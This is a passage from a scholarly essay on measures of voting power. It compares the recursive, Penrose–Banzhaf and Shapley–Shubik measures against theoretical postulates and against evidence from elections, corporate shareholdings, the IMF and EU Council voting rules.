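As n grows, the average approaches one half. Among a million voters with equal votes, each has a recursive power of just over 1/2 and a Penrose–Banzhaf power of about 1/1,250. A dictator has a power of 1 by both measures, so each of the million voters has just over half a dictator's power by the recursive measure.

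The figure makes sense as an expected contribution. The voter is on the winning side about half the time, and if everyone votes by coin toss, that side is seldom much larger than it needs to be, so nearly all its votes are needed at the end of the walk. But the figure is hard to accept as a measure of influence. The scores add up to about half a million, so they are not shares of the responsibility for one result either. A citizen's power also hardly depends on how many others vote with her, so the reasoning behind Penrose's square-root rule has no counterpart here.

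### Four tests that all three measures pass

Theorists also judge measures by *postulates*, conditions that any reasonable measure should satisfy, and often call a violation a paradox. The most basic postulates include the anonymity and dummy conditions from Dubey's axioms. They also require that only dummies have no power and that adding a dummy leaves everyone else's power unchanged. *A Recursive Measure* lists four main postulates beyond these.

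*Dominance* requires that if one voter can replace another in any winning coalition without making it lose, the first voter should have at least as much power as the second. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], voter 1 can replace voter 2 but not the reverse, and all three measures give voter 1 more power. Deegan and Packel's index fails this test because it can give a smaller voter more power than a larger one.

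*Donation* requires that a voter who gives some of her weight to another, with the quota unchanged, does not gain power. If voter 1 gives one vote to voter 2, the rule becomes [3; 1, 2, 1] and the two exchange positions. Voter 1's recursive power falls from 5/6 to 17/48. For measures that count only critical votes, the condition holds in general because whenever the donor is critical after the gift, she would also have been critical before it, so she can lose opportunities but not gain any.

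The *minimum-power bloc* postulate requires a bloc to have at least as much power as its most powerful member had alone. If voters 2 and 3 merge, a proposal needs the support of both the bloc and voter 1. The bloc then has more power than either member had before by all three measures: 5/8 compared with 17/48 by the recursive measure, 1/2 compared with 1/4 by the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, and 1/2 compared with 1/6 by the Shapley–Shubik index.

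The political scientist Steven Brams expected in 1975 that a bloc would have at least the sum of its members' separate powers. The recursive measure does not meet this stronger condition, since the bloc's power of 5/8 is less than its members' total of 17/24. Abizadeh and Vetta agree with Felsenthal and Machover that no measure should have to meet it, because the members of a bloc give up the freedom to vote against one another.

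### What counts as a quarrel

The fourth test is that two voters should not gain power when they quarrel, meaning that they stop cooperating effectively. Brams reported that both the Shapley–Shubik index and the normalised Banzhaf index can rise for voters who quarrel, and concluded that voters may have an incentive to do so. Brian Barry called this conclusion "manifestly absurd" and rejected the indices because of it.

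Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels*, think that Barry's criticism fails. Both indices measure shares of a total, so two voters who quarrel can increase their shares if the quarrel hurts the others more than it hurts them. They also think that nobody had yet defined a quarrel in a way that allowed a fair test.

An a priori measure treats all divisions as equally likely, so it cannot represent a quarrel as a reluctance to vote together. It has to represent the quarrel as a change in the voting rule instead. Abizadeh and Vetta suggest imagining that the voters on each side must present their votes jointly to whoever counts them. Two voters who happen to vote the same way may quarrel at this second stage and so fail to get their votes counted together.

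Felsenthal and Machover had defined a quarrel so that any proposal fails if both quarrelling voters say yes. Suppose that a dictator quarrels with a dummy. The dummy can now vote yes to defeat any proposal the dictator supports, and so becomes critical half the time. Any measure must then give the former dummy more power, so every measure would fail a test based on this definition. The problem arises because an extra yes-vote can now turn a pass into a failure. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that any definition of a quarrel that allows this has the same problem.

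They distinguish twelve kinds of quarrel by how severe it is, whether it affects both yes-votes and no-votes, and whether it is mutual. They accept only a weak quarrel that affects yes-votes and no-votes equally, in which case it makes no formal difference whether the quarrel is mutual. In such a quarrel, the two voters can still work with everyone else, but not with each other. If both say yes, the proposal passes only if it would have passed with just one of them in favour. If both say no, it fails only if it would have failed with just one of them against.

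Suppose voters 1 and 2 have such a quarrel under [3; 2, 1, 1]. Their yes-votes are no longer enough to pass a proposal, so voter 1 always needs voter 3, and voter 2 becomes a dummy. Voter 1's power falls from 5/6 to 5/8 by the recursive measure, from 3/4 to 1/2 by the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, and from 2/3 to 1/2 by the Shapley–Shubik index. Only voter 3, who has no part in the quarrel, gains. All three measures pass this version of the test under every rule.

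Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) gave an earlier definition of a quarrel in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*. If voter 1 quarrels with voter 2, they count voter 1's vote as the opposite of voter 2's, whatever voter 1 does. They offered a proof that such a quarrel never raises voter 2's chance of being critical. Abizadeh and Vetta give a counterexample with the rule [3; 2, 1, 1]. After the quarrel, a proposal passes exactly when voter 3 says yes and voter 2 says no. Voter 2 is then critical whenever voter 3 says yes, so her power rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

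The proof left this out because it counted a voter as critical only when her vote agreed with the result. Under the new rule, voter 2's yes can defeat a proposal but never help to pass one. The counterexample is correct, but it does not help the quarrel test separate the three measures, since they all pass the improved version.

### Five tests involving vetoers

In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta propose five tests on which the measures do differ. All five concern vetoers, and each has a counterpart for voters who can pass any proposal just by voting yes.

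Two *subadditivity* postulates limit the power of blocs. In the strong version, a bloc containing a vetoer must not have more power than its members' separate powers combined. The weak version applies only when every member is a vetoer. The main reason for the limit is that joining a vetoer adds nothing when the bloc votes no, because the vetoer's no is already enough to block the proposal.

Two *minimum-power* postulates set a lower limit on each vetoer's power. In the strong version, if a winning coalition has k members, any vetoer must have at least 1/k of a dictator's power. The weak version applies only to coalitions whose members are all vetoers. Abizadeh and Vetta reason that the members of a winning coalition could act together as a dictator, and that a vetoer should have at least as much power as the average member.

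The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails all four of these tests when three voters must decide unanimously. Each voter is a vetoer with a power of 1/4, below the required 1/3. Their powers total 3/4, but if they merge, the bloc is a dictator with a power of 1. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each voter 1/3, which meets both requirements exactly. The recursive measure gives each voter 5/12, for a total of 5/4.

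The Shapley–Shubik index fails the strong subadditivity test under [3; 2, 1, 1]. If voters 1 and 2 merge, they become a dictator with a power of 1, but their separate indices of 2/3 and 1/6 add up to only 5/6. Their separate recursive powers add up to about 1.19.

Under the *added-blocker* postulate, the ratio between two existing voters' powers should stay the same when a new voter with a veto joins and the rule is otherwise unchanged. Felsenthal and Machover argued for this because nothing about the new veto would help one existing voter more than the other. If a vetoer joins [3; 2, 1, 1], the Shapley–Shubik indices of voters 1 and 2 change from 2/3 and 1/6 to 5/12 and 1/12, so voter 1 goes from having four times voter 2's power to having five times. By the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, the ratio remains three to one.

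Abizadeh and Vetta changed this test to compare only *yes-power*, the part of a voter's power that comes from divisions in which she votes yes. (In the mirror version, the new voter can pass anything, and the test compares no-power.) By the recursive measure, voter 1 has twice the yes-power of voter 2 both before and after the vetoer joins.

The following table shows how the measures perform on the nine tests and on the original forms of two of them:

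| Test | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Donation | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Minimum-power bloc | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Weak quarrel on both sides | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Weak subadditivity | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Strong subadditivity | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Weak minimum power | Fails | Passes | Passes |
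| Strong minimum power | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Added blocker, as reworded | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Added blocker, original wording | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Blocker's share | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The minimum-power tests developed from the *blocker's share* postulate, also by Felsenthal and Machover. The postulate requires a vetoer's share of everyone's total power to be at least 1/k, where k is again the size of a winning coalition. Under [6; 4, 2, 1, 1, 1], the voter with weight 4 is a vetoer and needs only the voter with weight 2 to pass a proposal, so her share should be at least one half, but the recursive measure gives her about 45 per cent.

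### Whether the tests favour the recursive measure

The recursive measure passes all five tests as Abizadeh and Vetta state them, while the Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails four and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two. Abizadeh and Vetta think this considerably strengthens the case for their measure. How much it does depends on whether someone who did not already favour partial credit would accept the tests.

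A defender of the Penrose–Banzhaf measure can easily reject the minimum-power tests. If ten people must decide unanimously, each can change the result only when the other nine all vote yes. If they vote by coin toss, the chance of this is 1/512, but the test requires at least 1/10. That minimum makes sense if the ten are dividing a dictator's power. But if power is influence on the result, there is no fixed amount to divide, and a rule can leave every voter with very little.

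The subadditivity tests have a different problem. Abizadeh and Vetta themselves say that in general a bloc's power may reasonably exceed the sum of its members' powers. One of their examples is a bloc of three voters who must decide unanimously. These voters could achieve nothing by voting against one another, so they lose little by giving up the freedom to do so. Later in the paper, Abizadeh and Vetta use the same three voters as a counterexample to the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. All three were vetoers in the first case too, so it is hard to see why the earlier explanation should no longer apply.

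The added-blocker test is better evidence against the Shapley–Shubik index, because the index fails both versions of the test and Felsenthal and Machover proposed it long before the recursive measure existed. The recursive measure fails the original version, so the test is not good evidence for that measure. When a vetoer joins [3; 2, 1, 1], the ratio of voter 1's full recursive power to voter 2's rises from about 2.35 to 2.58.

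Abizadeh and Vetta have a coherent reason for the new wording. A critical voter is critical whichever way she votes, so a measure that counts only critical votes gives each voter as much yes-power as no-power. Partial credit breaks this symmetry, and an extra veto can then affect some voters more than others, depending on how much of their power is yes-power. But this reason applies only to measures that give partial credit. Passing the reworded test shows that such a measure is consistent with its own principles, but it doesn't show that unneeded votes deserve credit.

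They also have a fair reason for setting aside the blocker's share postulate. The postulate fits the question of how much someone buying a whole winning coalition would pay for a vetoer's vote, and Felsenthal and Machover themselves justified it in terms of P-power. But the minimum-power tests keep much of the same reasoning about an average member's share.

Laruelle and Valenciano had already doubted in 2005 that most postulates could tell good measures from bad ones. They tested the chance of being critical and the chance of success, allowing any probabilities for the divisions of votes. Both measures always satisfy the donation and bloc postulates, and both satisfy dominance whenever the probability of a division depends only on the number of yes votes. Yet success does not measure influence, since even a dummy can succeed, and the basic postulate about dummies is needed to rule it out.

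The one exception they found was the *bicameral* postulate, which applies when a proposal must pass two chambers. It requires that a member who has more power than another within their chamber also have more in the whole system. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure satisfies this postulate because adding a second chamber multiplies the power of everyone in the first by the same number, the chance that the second approves. The Shapley–Shubik index does not satisfy it. Abizadeh and Vetta remark in a footnote that this postulate raises the same issue about yes-power and no-power as the added-blocker test, and they do not list it among the postulates that support their measure.

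Passing a test chosen by a measure's own author is still some evidence for the measure, because it might have failed. Deegan and Packel's index shows that a measure with a plausible rationale can give very odd results, and the recursive measure avoids several of them. But the recursive measure's authors wrote or reworded the tests on which it does better than both older measures. The case for it therefore rests mainly on the argument about the assassins, and the tests are unlikely to persuade someone who rejects that argument.

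All three measures do worse on other tests. Laruelle and Valenciano describe a four-party parliament in which a large right-wing party can pass a proposal with any one of three small left-wing parties, as can the three small parties together. Suppose the left always votes together against the right, and each side is equally likely to vote yes. The small parties are then always critical and the large party never is, although the large party has the better position under the rule. The recursive measure gives the same figures, 1 for each small party and 0 for the large one. It is thus reasonable to require dominance of a measure of a priori power, but not of one calculated from how people actually vote.

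Their other example concerns a voter who gains a follower. Three people decide by simple majority. With probability 9/16, voters 1 and 3 say yes and voter 2 says no, and each of the other seven divisions has probability 1/16. Voter 2 then decides always to vote as voter 1 does. Voter 1 now always gets the result she votes for, but her chance of being critical falls from 3/4 to 1/4, because many votes that used to be 2–1 are now 3–0. Her recursive power, which gives partial credit, falls less, from 5/6 to 3/4. Laruelle and Valenciano see nothing paradoxical in this, since a voter with a loyal follower often has more support than she needs.

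## Which ways of voting to average over

When voter 2 decided always to copy voter 1, voter 1's chance of being critical fell from 3/4 to 1/4, although the rule stayed the same. A voter's opportunities depend on how the others vote, so any single figure for her power must assign a weight to each configuration of their votes. One could weight configurations by how often they occur, or weight them equally on the view that frequency has nothing to do with power.

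Counting configurations still involves choosing which ways of voting to average over. As Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) point out in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, the count gives the same figures as a model in which everyone votes by tossing a coin. They think the probability model is more fundamental than the count, and that researchers should therefore check it against real votes.

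### Testing coin tosses against elections

Under the coin-toss model, random differences between voters mostly cancel out in a large electorate, so the winner's typical lead, as a share of the vote, should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. With a million voters, the lead would typically be about a tenth of a percentage point, but real elections of that size are seldom so close.

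Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the prediction in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. They compared margins with numbers of voters in every American state at the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They also used elections to both chambers of the state legislatures, the House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992, and the US Senate, as well as European national elections from 1950 to 1998. Outside the presidential data, they dropped contests in which the loser had less than 10 per cent of the vote.

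They fitted a curve to each set of results, with the margin proportional to nᵅ. α would be −0.5 if votes were coin tosses, and 0 if the margin did not depend on the number of voters. The best fit for the presidential votes was −0.16. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in voters roughly halves the margin, whereas coin tosses would cut it to a tenth. α was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 in every other set, and they put the overall value at about −0.1.

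Margins are indirect evidence of how often a vote is decisive, but there is little direct evidence. Gelman and colleagues count about 20,000 contested House elections in a hundred years. None ended in a tie, and about 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. If typical margins shrink as n to the power −0.1, the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly as n to the power −0.9, which is much closer to 1/n than to the 1/√n of the coin-toss model.

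The model fails because people in the same place, and often in the whole country, change their minds together. In 2000 California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's from one election to the next, but it varies more than that. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested this explanation with a simulation. For each election year they shifted the results in all 435 congressional districts by the same amount to make the country evenly divided, then dealt the districts at random into imaginary states. This removed the national, regional and state swings. The best-fitting exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that coin tosses imply. Voters within a district still resembled each other, so the square-root pattern needs only that large states contain more independent blocks than small ones,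 but real states do not seem to meet even that condition.

Quite mild agreement among neighbours can produce the observed pattern. Gelman and colleagues place voters at the tips of a tree in which every branch splits in two, and each new branch takes the opposite side from its parent about 5 per cent of the time. Margins in this model shrink at the rate found in the presidential data, but their overall size is wrong. Gelman and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration.

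### Why the chance of a tie falls as 1/n

Take an odd number of voters, n, who decide by simple majority. A voter is critical if the other n − 1 split evenly. Their yes-votes can total anything from 0 to n − 1, so the possible shares lie about 1/n apart. If a smooth curve describes how likely each share is, and f is the height of the curve at one half, then

chance of being critical ≈ f / n.

The curve's height at one half, f, depends on how competitive elections are. If the curve is the same for small and large electorates, f is constant and the chance falls as 1/n. When voters toss coins, however, the curve narrows as the electorate grows and f rises in proportion to √n, so the chance falls as √n/n, or 1/√n.

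Under the shared unknown probability behind the Shapley–Shubik index, the chance that the other voters split evenly is exactly 1/n, because all n of their possible totals are equally likely and only one is an even split. With five voters the chance is 1/5, compared with 3/8 for coin tosses. The chance falls at about the right rate as n grows, but the assumption makes a unanimous electorate as likely as a tied one, so the results are far too spread out for most elections.

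A real count can end in recounts and lawsuits, as in Florida in 2000, and then nobody can identify a single vote that decided the result. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi show that the formula still holds to a good approximation. One more vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning over a range of close results, and these small increases add up to f/n.

### What happens to square-root weights

Penrose's rule gives a country of 100 million people ten times the power in the assembly of a country of one million. If a citizen's chance of deciding the vote at home falls as 1/n, a citizen of the large country has a hundredth of the chance that a citizen of the small country has. Her delegate has ten times the power, so she ends up with a tenth of the other citizen's power. With the estimated exponent of 0.9 instead of 1, she has about a sixth. If power in the assembly were proportional to population,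 she would have about 1.6 times the other citizen's power with the same exponent of 0.9.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi conclude that weights proportional to population are "basically fair". Strictly, their estimates favour weights proportional to population to the power 0.9, but they hesitate to recommend that rule because the proportional one is simpler to explain.

Banzhaf's ranking of American voters also depends on the assumption that a voter's chance of swinging their own state falls as 1/√n. He gave a New Yorker nearly twice an Alaskan's power. If we keep his figures for the states' power in the Electoral College but let that chance fall as 1/n, the New Yorker has less than a quarter of the Alaskan's power. Election forecasts suggest a smaller difference than either calculation, with estimates of the chance of a decisive vote varying little with state size in the presidential elections from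 1952 to 1992, excluding 1968. Voters in the smallest states had a slightly higher chance on average, because every state has at least three electoral votes.

Penrose also argued from the net number of people a delegate represents, the majority minus the minority. If a constituency divides 51 to 49, this surplus is 2 per cent of the voters. If voters decide by coin toss, the surplus grows as √n, which again favours square-root weights. But if percentage margins hardly depend on constituency size, it grows almost in proportion to n, and the same argument supports proportional weights.

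### Who controls a company

Companies provide a different kind of evidence, because business people have views about which shareholders are in control. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, the economist Leech calculated the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices for the shareholders of 444 large British companies in 1985 or 1986, none of which had a majority owner. He knew every holding above 0.25 per cent. For the remaining shares, he did the calculations twice, first assuming that as few people as possible held them and then that they were spread among infinitely many tiny holders.

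Leech took his standard of comparison mainly from Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who studied American corporations in 1932. They judged that a holding of about 20 per cent was usually enough for working control if the other shares were widely scattered. The London Stock Exchange's rules set the threshold for control at 30 per cent. Leech therefore expected the largest shareholder's index to be close to 1 almost always when the holding was above 30 per cent, often when it was between 20 and 30, sometimes when it was between 15 and 20, and virtually never when it was below 15. He expected a large second shareholder to usually reduce the index.

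The table counts the companies in which the largest holder's index was above 0.95. Where there are two numbers, they come from the two assumptions about the missing holdings.

| Largest holding | Companies | Shapley–Shubik above 0.95 | Normalised Banzhaf above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 2 or 3 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0 | 11 or 14 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0 | 4 or 10 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0 | 0 or 3 |
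| Under 15% | 268 | 0 | 0 |

Two companies show the difference. The largest shareholder in Sun Life had 22.2 per cent and the next had 3.5 per cent, while the two largest in Liberty had 22.6 per cent each. One would expect the largest shareholder to be much stronger in Sun Life. The Banzhaf index gives that shareholder at least 0.98 in Sun Life and between 0.20 and 0.23 in Liberty, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index gives 0.28 and 0.25.

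Leech rejects the Shapley–Shubik index for this purpose and finds no reason to reject the Banzhaf index. Taken literally, though, his criteria are not fully met by the Banzhaf index either. It gives only 29 or 32 of the 49 largest holders with more than 30 per cent a value above 0.95, which is not "almost always". Leech expects exceptions where a second large holder stands in the way, and many of these companies had one. He also cites earlier tests by William Riker, who found that French deputies who changed party in 1953–54 did not gain power as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, and by Brams, who found that the Banzhaf index better described the relative power of the House and Senate.

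The evidence of control may partly reflect things that neither index measures. Berle and Means included in control the ability to attract proxies from scattered owners, who then follow the large shareholder instead of voting independently. Many small shareholders do not vote at all. If fewer than a quarter of the other shares were voted, a holder of 20 per cent would have a majority of the votes cast, however we average over divisions. So the Banzhaf index may describe these companies well for reasons unrelated to its assumption that shareholders vote as if by tossing a coin. The Shapley–Shubik index has meanwhile remained "a key tool for analyzing corporate control", according to *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026).

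### One large member and many small ones

Like Leech's companies, the International Monetary Fund has a few large members and many small ones. Its Board of Governors has 191 members, whose votes depend mostly on their financial contributions. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) shows how this structure affects the indices, using an example in which one voter has 20 per cent of the weight and small voters share the rest equally. Under a simple majority, the large voter's normalised Banzhaf index is 48 per cent with 50 small voters, 74 per cent with 100 and 99.9 per cent with 300. Its Shapley–Shubik index stays near 25 per cent throughout.

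The cause is the same as for the shareholder with 400 of 1,000 shares. Here the large voter is critical when between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent of the small voters say yes. This is almost certain when many small voters each decide by tossing a coin, but it happens only a quarter of the time when they all share one probability of saying yes, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Petróczy uses only the Banzhaf index for the IMF, citing Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index understates the influence of the largest member. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes and a normalised Banzhaf index of 23.26 per cent when a simple majority decides. Raising the threshold to 58 per cent would lower its index to 16.93 per cent, close to its share of the votes. But Leech's evidence comes from British shareholders, and Petróczy does not test the Banzhaf index against how IMF members have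 voted, so the case for using it here depends on how closely governments resemble those shareholders.

Some important IMF decisions need 85 per cent of the votes. For these, the index gives the United States, Japan, China and Germany 2.90 per cent each, although only the United States can block such a decision alone. This veto hardly affects the index because the index assumes that members vote by coin toss, which rarely produces 85 per cent in favour. When it does, the total is nearly always only just enough, so Japan's 6.14 per cent of the votes is needed too. If the proposals that reach a vote usually have wide support, an American veto matters much more often than a Japanese vote against, and the equal figures, though correct for coin tosses, would be a poor guide to who can stop a proposal.

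The elections seem to count against coin tosses and the companies in favour of an index that assumes them. There is less conflict than this suggests, because a citizen needs an exact tie to be critical, whereas a large shareholder needs only a fairly even split. The following table adds a third assumption, a shared probability that can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6:

| Each small voter's chance of saying yes | Chance that one voter among a million is critical | Chance that a 20% holder facing many tiny ones is critical |
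|---|---|---|
| One half, independently | 1 in 1,250 | Almost 1 |
| Shared, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/4 |
| Shared, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 in 200,000 | Almost 1 |

The range from 0.4 to 0.6 is only an example, but it produces both the 1/n decline found in elections and the controlling shareholder that Leech expected. So we can accept both sets of evidence without adopting either index's assumption.

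### Judging a rule and predicting votes

Besides their puzzle about the Mediterranean bloc, Garrett and Tsebelis had broader objections to using power indices for the European Union. Felsenthal and Machover report their argument that the indices cannot represent the complicated procedure connecting the Commission, the Council and the Parliament, and that they leave out what the governments want. A government whose views lie at one extreme will seldom be needed in a coalition, however many votes it has.

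Felsenthal and Machover reply to the objection about procedure that the distribution of power within the Council is worth knowing by itself. Theorists can also combine the rules of several bodies into one larger rule, and treat abstention as a separate option where it is one, as in the Parliament. This answers part of the objection, since a combined rule shows whose approval a law needs. But it treats the text of the law as fixed, so it leaves out the advantage of the body that drafts it.

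Felsenthal and Machover give their usual defence of leaving preferences out, which is that a priori measures are meant to judge a rule and not to predict votes. Britain and Spain may disagree about fishing and agree on the next question, so it would be wrong to fit a constitution to current alliances. They accept that a study of actual power must include preferences, but want the a priori figures as a benchmark to show how much of a country's power comes from the rule and how much from its allies.

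This is a good answer to Garrett and Tsebelis, at least where someone is choosing a rule that will outlast the present governments. The election data are harder to dismiss, because they concern a pattern that persists when governments change. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi do not object to a priori rules as such, but they ask that an a priori model be right on average about the bodies to which people apply it. They remark that nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes to make up for being far from the political centre. Gelman and colleagues likewise warn that weights meant to equalise power in the 2000 election would have had to favour Massachusetts over New Mexico, where the vote was close, and might need changing once either state's politics shifted.

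Leech defends equal weighting differently, in a passage that Gelman, Katz and Bafumi quote. He argues that every combination of votes counts because every member has the right to vote either way, and that there is no need to claim that ignorance makes the combinations equally likely. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi reply that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations equally. In a model where neighbours tend to agree, every voter can have exactly the same position, yet the chance of a decisive vote can fall at any rate from 1/√n to 1/n as the number of voters, n, grows.

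This reply seems decisive against the square-root rule as a recommendation. The rule compares citizens of large and small countries, and that comparison depends on how quickly the chance of a tie falls as the electorate grows, which we cannot infer from everyone's equal right to vote. The reply is weaker against equal weighting inside a council, since the data come from mass elections and do not show how ministers vote.

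### Whether a capacity can depend on other people's habits

Some theorists object to any weighting by likelihood, however good the data. They think of power as a capacity that a voter has under the rule, which should not depend on how other people tend to vote. For example, suppose five voters decide by simple majority, and the fifth votes by tossing a coin. If the first two share an unknown probability t of voting yes and the next two vote yes with probability 1 − t, the fifth is critical with probability 0.53. If all four share the probability t, her chance is only 0.20. Since she has the same vote under the same rule in both cases, one may well prefer to say that her power is the same and only her circumstances differ.

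Braham and Steffen (2002), in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, discuss this objection at length but finally reject it. Their main example shows that weighting by likelihood can rank a heavier voter below a lighter one. The rule is [51; 30, 26, 16, 12, 9, 7]. If all divisions are equally likely, the voter with 30 is critical in 18 of the 32 ways the others can vote, and the voter with 26 in 14. In the weighted case, the voter with 30 votes by coin toss, the voters with 26, 16 and 12 say yes with the same unknown probability t, and the last two say yes with probability 1 − t. The voter with 30 is then critical with probability 0.40, and the voter with 26 with probability 0.47.

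The reversal comes from the three voters who tend to agree. Together they have 54 votes, enough to pass a proposal, while the other three have only 46. So the heaviest voter is never critical when those three vote alike, which they now do half the time instead of a quarter. The voter with 26 votes gains from this tendency to agree. She is always critical when the voters with 16 and 12 agree and the heaviest voter opposes them, which now happens a third of the time instead of a quarter.

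Such a ranking violates dominance, which Felsenthal and Machover consider essential for a measure of a priori power. On the usual view, the example shows only that an a priori measure should exclude information about voters' habits. Braham and Steffen answer that nobody can calculate voting power without some assumption about behaviour. Treating all divisions as equally likely means assuming that voters decide separately and are each equally likely to vote yes or no, which describes only one of many kinds of organisation.

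Braham and Steffen give the example of a bank whose lending staff and risk managers vote together on large loans. The two groups have opposite tasks, and their contracts reward them accordingly, so anyone who takes a seat on the committee can be expected to vote in a certain way. Braham and Steffen argue that this information is still a priori, because it concerns the positions and not the people who hold them. They attribute the lighter voter's advantage to her place in the organisation, which they count as a resource alongside her voting weight.

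The bank example is persuasive as long as the contracts are a fixed part of the committee. If the directors could change the contracts and keep the voting rule, they would want to know what the contracts and the rule each contribute, and they could not learn this from a measure that combines the two.

Someone who thinks of power as a capacity can compare these two voters without probabilities. The voter with weight 30 can replace the voter with weight 26 wherever that voter helps pass a proposal, but the reverse is not always true. Such comparisons rank the voters under any weighted rule, but they do not measure how far apart the voters are. That depends on how much each swing counts, which the rule alone does not determine.

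## Whether a voter's own vote and preferences should count

Under [3; 2, 1, 1], voter 2's own vote does not affect whether she is critical, but it can affect whether she succeeds. If the other two both vote yes, the proposal passes whatever voter 2 does, and she gets the result she voted for only if she voted yes. A measure of success therefore depends partly on how she votes, which in turn depends on what she wants. Theorists disagree about whether a measure of power should also depend on a voter's own vote and preferences.

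### Success and luck

In 1980 Brian Barry divided success into two parts:

success = decisiveness + luck

Decisiveness is the chance of being critical, and luck is the chance of getting the result one voted for without being critical. Voter 2 succeeds in five of the eight divisions. She is critical in two of them and lucky in the other three, which are the two unanimous divisions and the one in which only voter 3 votes yes. If all divisions are equally likely, her chance of success is 5/8 = 1/4 + 3/8. The table compares her with voter 1 and with a fourth voter who has no weight:

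| Voter | Success | Decisiveness | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 7/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| Voter 2 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| A voter with no weight | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

When all divisions are equally likely, luck is half the chance of not being critical, which is Penrose's identity in another form. Barry's equation holds for any probabilities, but Laruelle, Valenciano and Martínez (2004), in *Success versus decisiveness*, prove that Penrose's holds for every voter under every rule only if all divisions are equally likely. They suggest that "irrelevance" might be a better word than "luck", since the voter's own vote made no difference.

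We can see from the equation why it is a mistake to treat success as influence. If the dummy in Machover's *Discussion topic* always agrees with the dictator, both always succeed, but the dummy succeeds only by luck, while the dictator's success comes entirely from being decisive.

In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2003) describe a group of boys who decide what to do each afternoon. Their leader proposes an activity, and the others accept or reject it by majority vote. The leader's little brother may come along but has no say. Because the brothers have similar tastes, he usually likes the chosen activity more than the voters do. Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt (1999) proposed an index that measures a person's power by how close results come, on average, to what that person wants. This index would rank the little brother above the voters.

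Barry's equation also has a weakness, because it counts every vote that was not critical as luck. In Wilmers's example, where nobody is ever critical, all the voters' success counts as luck, although their votes produced the results. Someone who accepts Abizadeh's argument about the assassins would want to count part of this success as power.

### Success when voting yes and when voting no

Laruelle, Valenciano and Martínez accept that success is not power, but they think success is the better guide for choosing a voting rule. They quote Moberg, who said that in the 2000 Nice negotiations over votes in the Council of Ministers, governments wanted to protect their essential interests together with like-minded countries and hardly cared whether they held the pivotal position.

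Their method comes from Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*. It uses a voting rule and a probability for each division to calculate a voter's chances of succeeding and of being critical. One can also calculate these chances separately for when she votes yes and when she votes no. If all divisions are equally likely, voter 2 is critical a quarter of the time in both cases, but she succeeds half the time when she votes yes and three quarters of the time when she votes no, because most proposals fail.

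The difference can be much greater. If ten people must decide unanimously, a member who votes no always succeeds, while one who votes yes succeeds only once in 512 times. In general, if A is the chance that a proposal passes and all divisions are equally likely,

success when voting yes = A + ½ψ

success when voting no = (1 − A) + ½ψ.

*Success versus decisiveness* applies these measures to three rules proposed for a Council of 25 members. Each rule required the support of at least 13 countries and a weighted majority as well. The Nice rule used negotiated weights, the Convention rule required 60 per cent of the population, and a Spanish proposal raised this to 66 per cent. These are the results for the largest and smallest countries:

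| Probability | Nice | Spanish proposal | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposal passes | 0.036 | 0.148 | 0.225 |
| Germany succeeds when voting yes | 0.063 | 0.269 | 0.379 |
| Germany succeeds when voting no | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.930 |
| Malta succeeds when voting yes | 0.039 | 0.157 | 0.243 |
| Malta succeeds when voting no | 0.967 | 0.861 | 0.794 |

Every country has its highest chance of being critical and its highest overall chance of success under the Convention rule. But a government that mainly fears being outvoted would prefer the Nice rule. The choice depends on how much each government wants the Council to act, so large and small countries need not be on opposite sides.

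These figures are useful to a government deciding which rule to accept, but they show little about the effect of its own vote. Under the Nice rule, a proposal that Malta opposes fails with probability 0.967, but one opposed by a country with no vote would fail with probability 0.964, the same as any proposal. Even Germany's vote raises this probability by only 0.028, to 0.992, which Laruelle and colleagues describe as great veto power.

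### When opportunities differ with the voter's own vote

The chance of being critical is the same for a yes-vote and a no-vote if people vote independently. If their votes are related, the two chances can differ. Suppose that everyone under [3; 2, 1, 1] shares the unknown probability p of voting yes that gives the Shapley–Shubik index. A yes from voter 1 is then evidence that p is high. Voter 1 is critical unless both of the others vote no, so her chance of being critical when she votes yes is

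1 − ∫ 2p(1 − p)² dp = 5/6,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and the factor 2p gives more weight to higher values of p. When she votes no, low values of p are more likely, and her chance is only 1/2. Her index of 2/3 is the average of the two.

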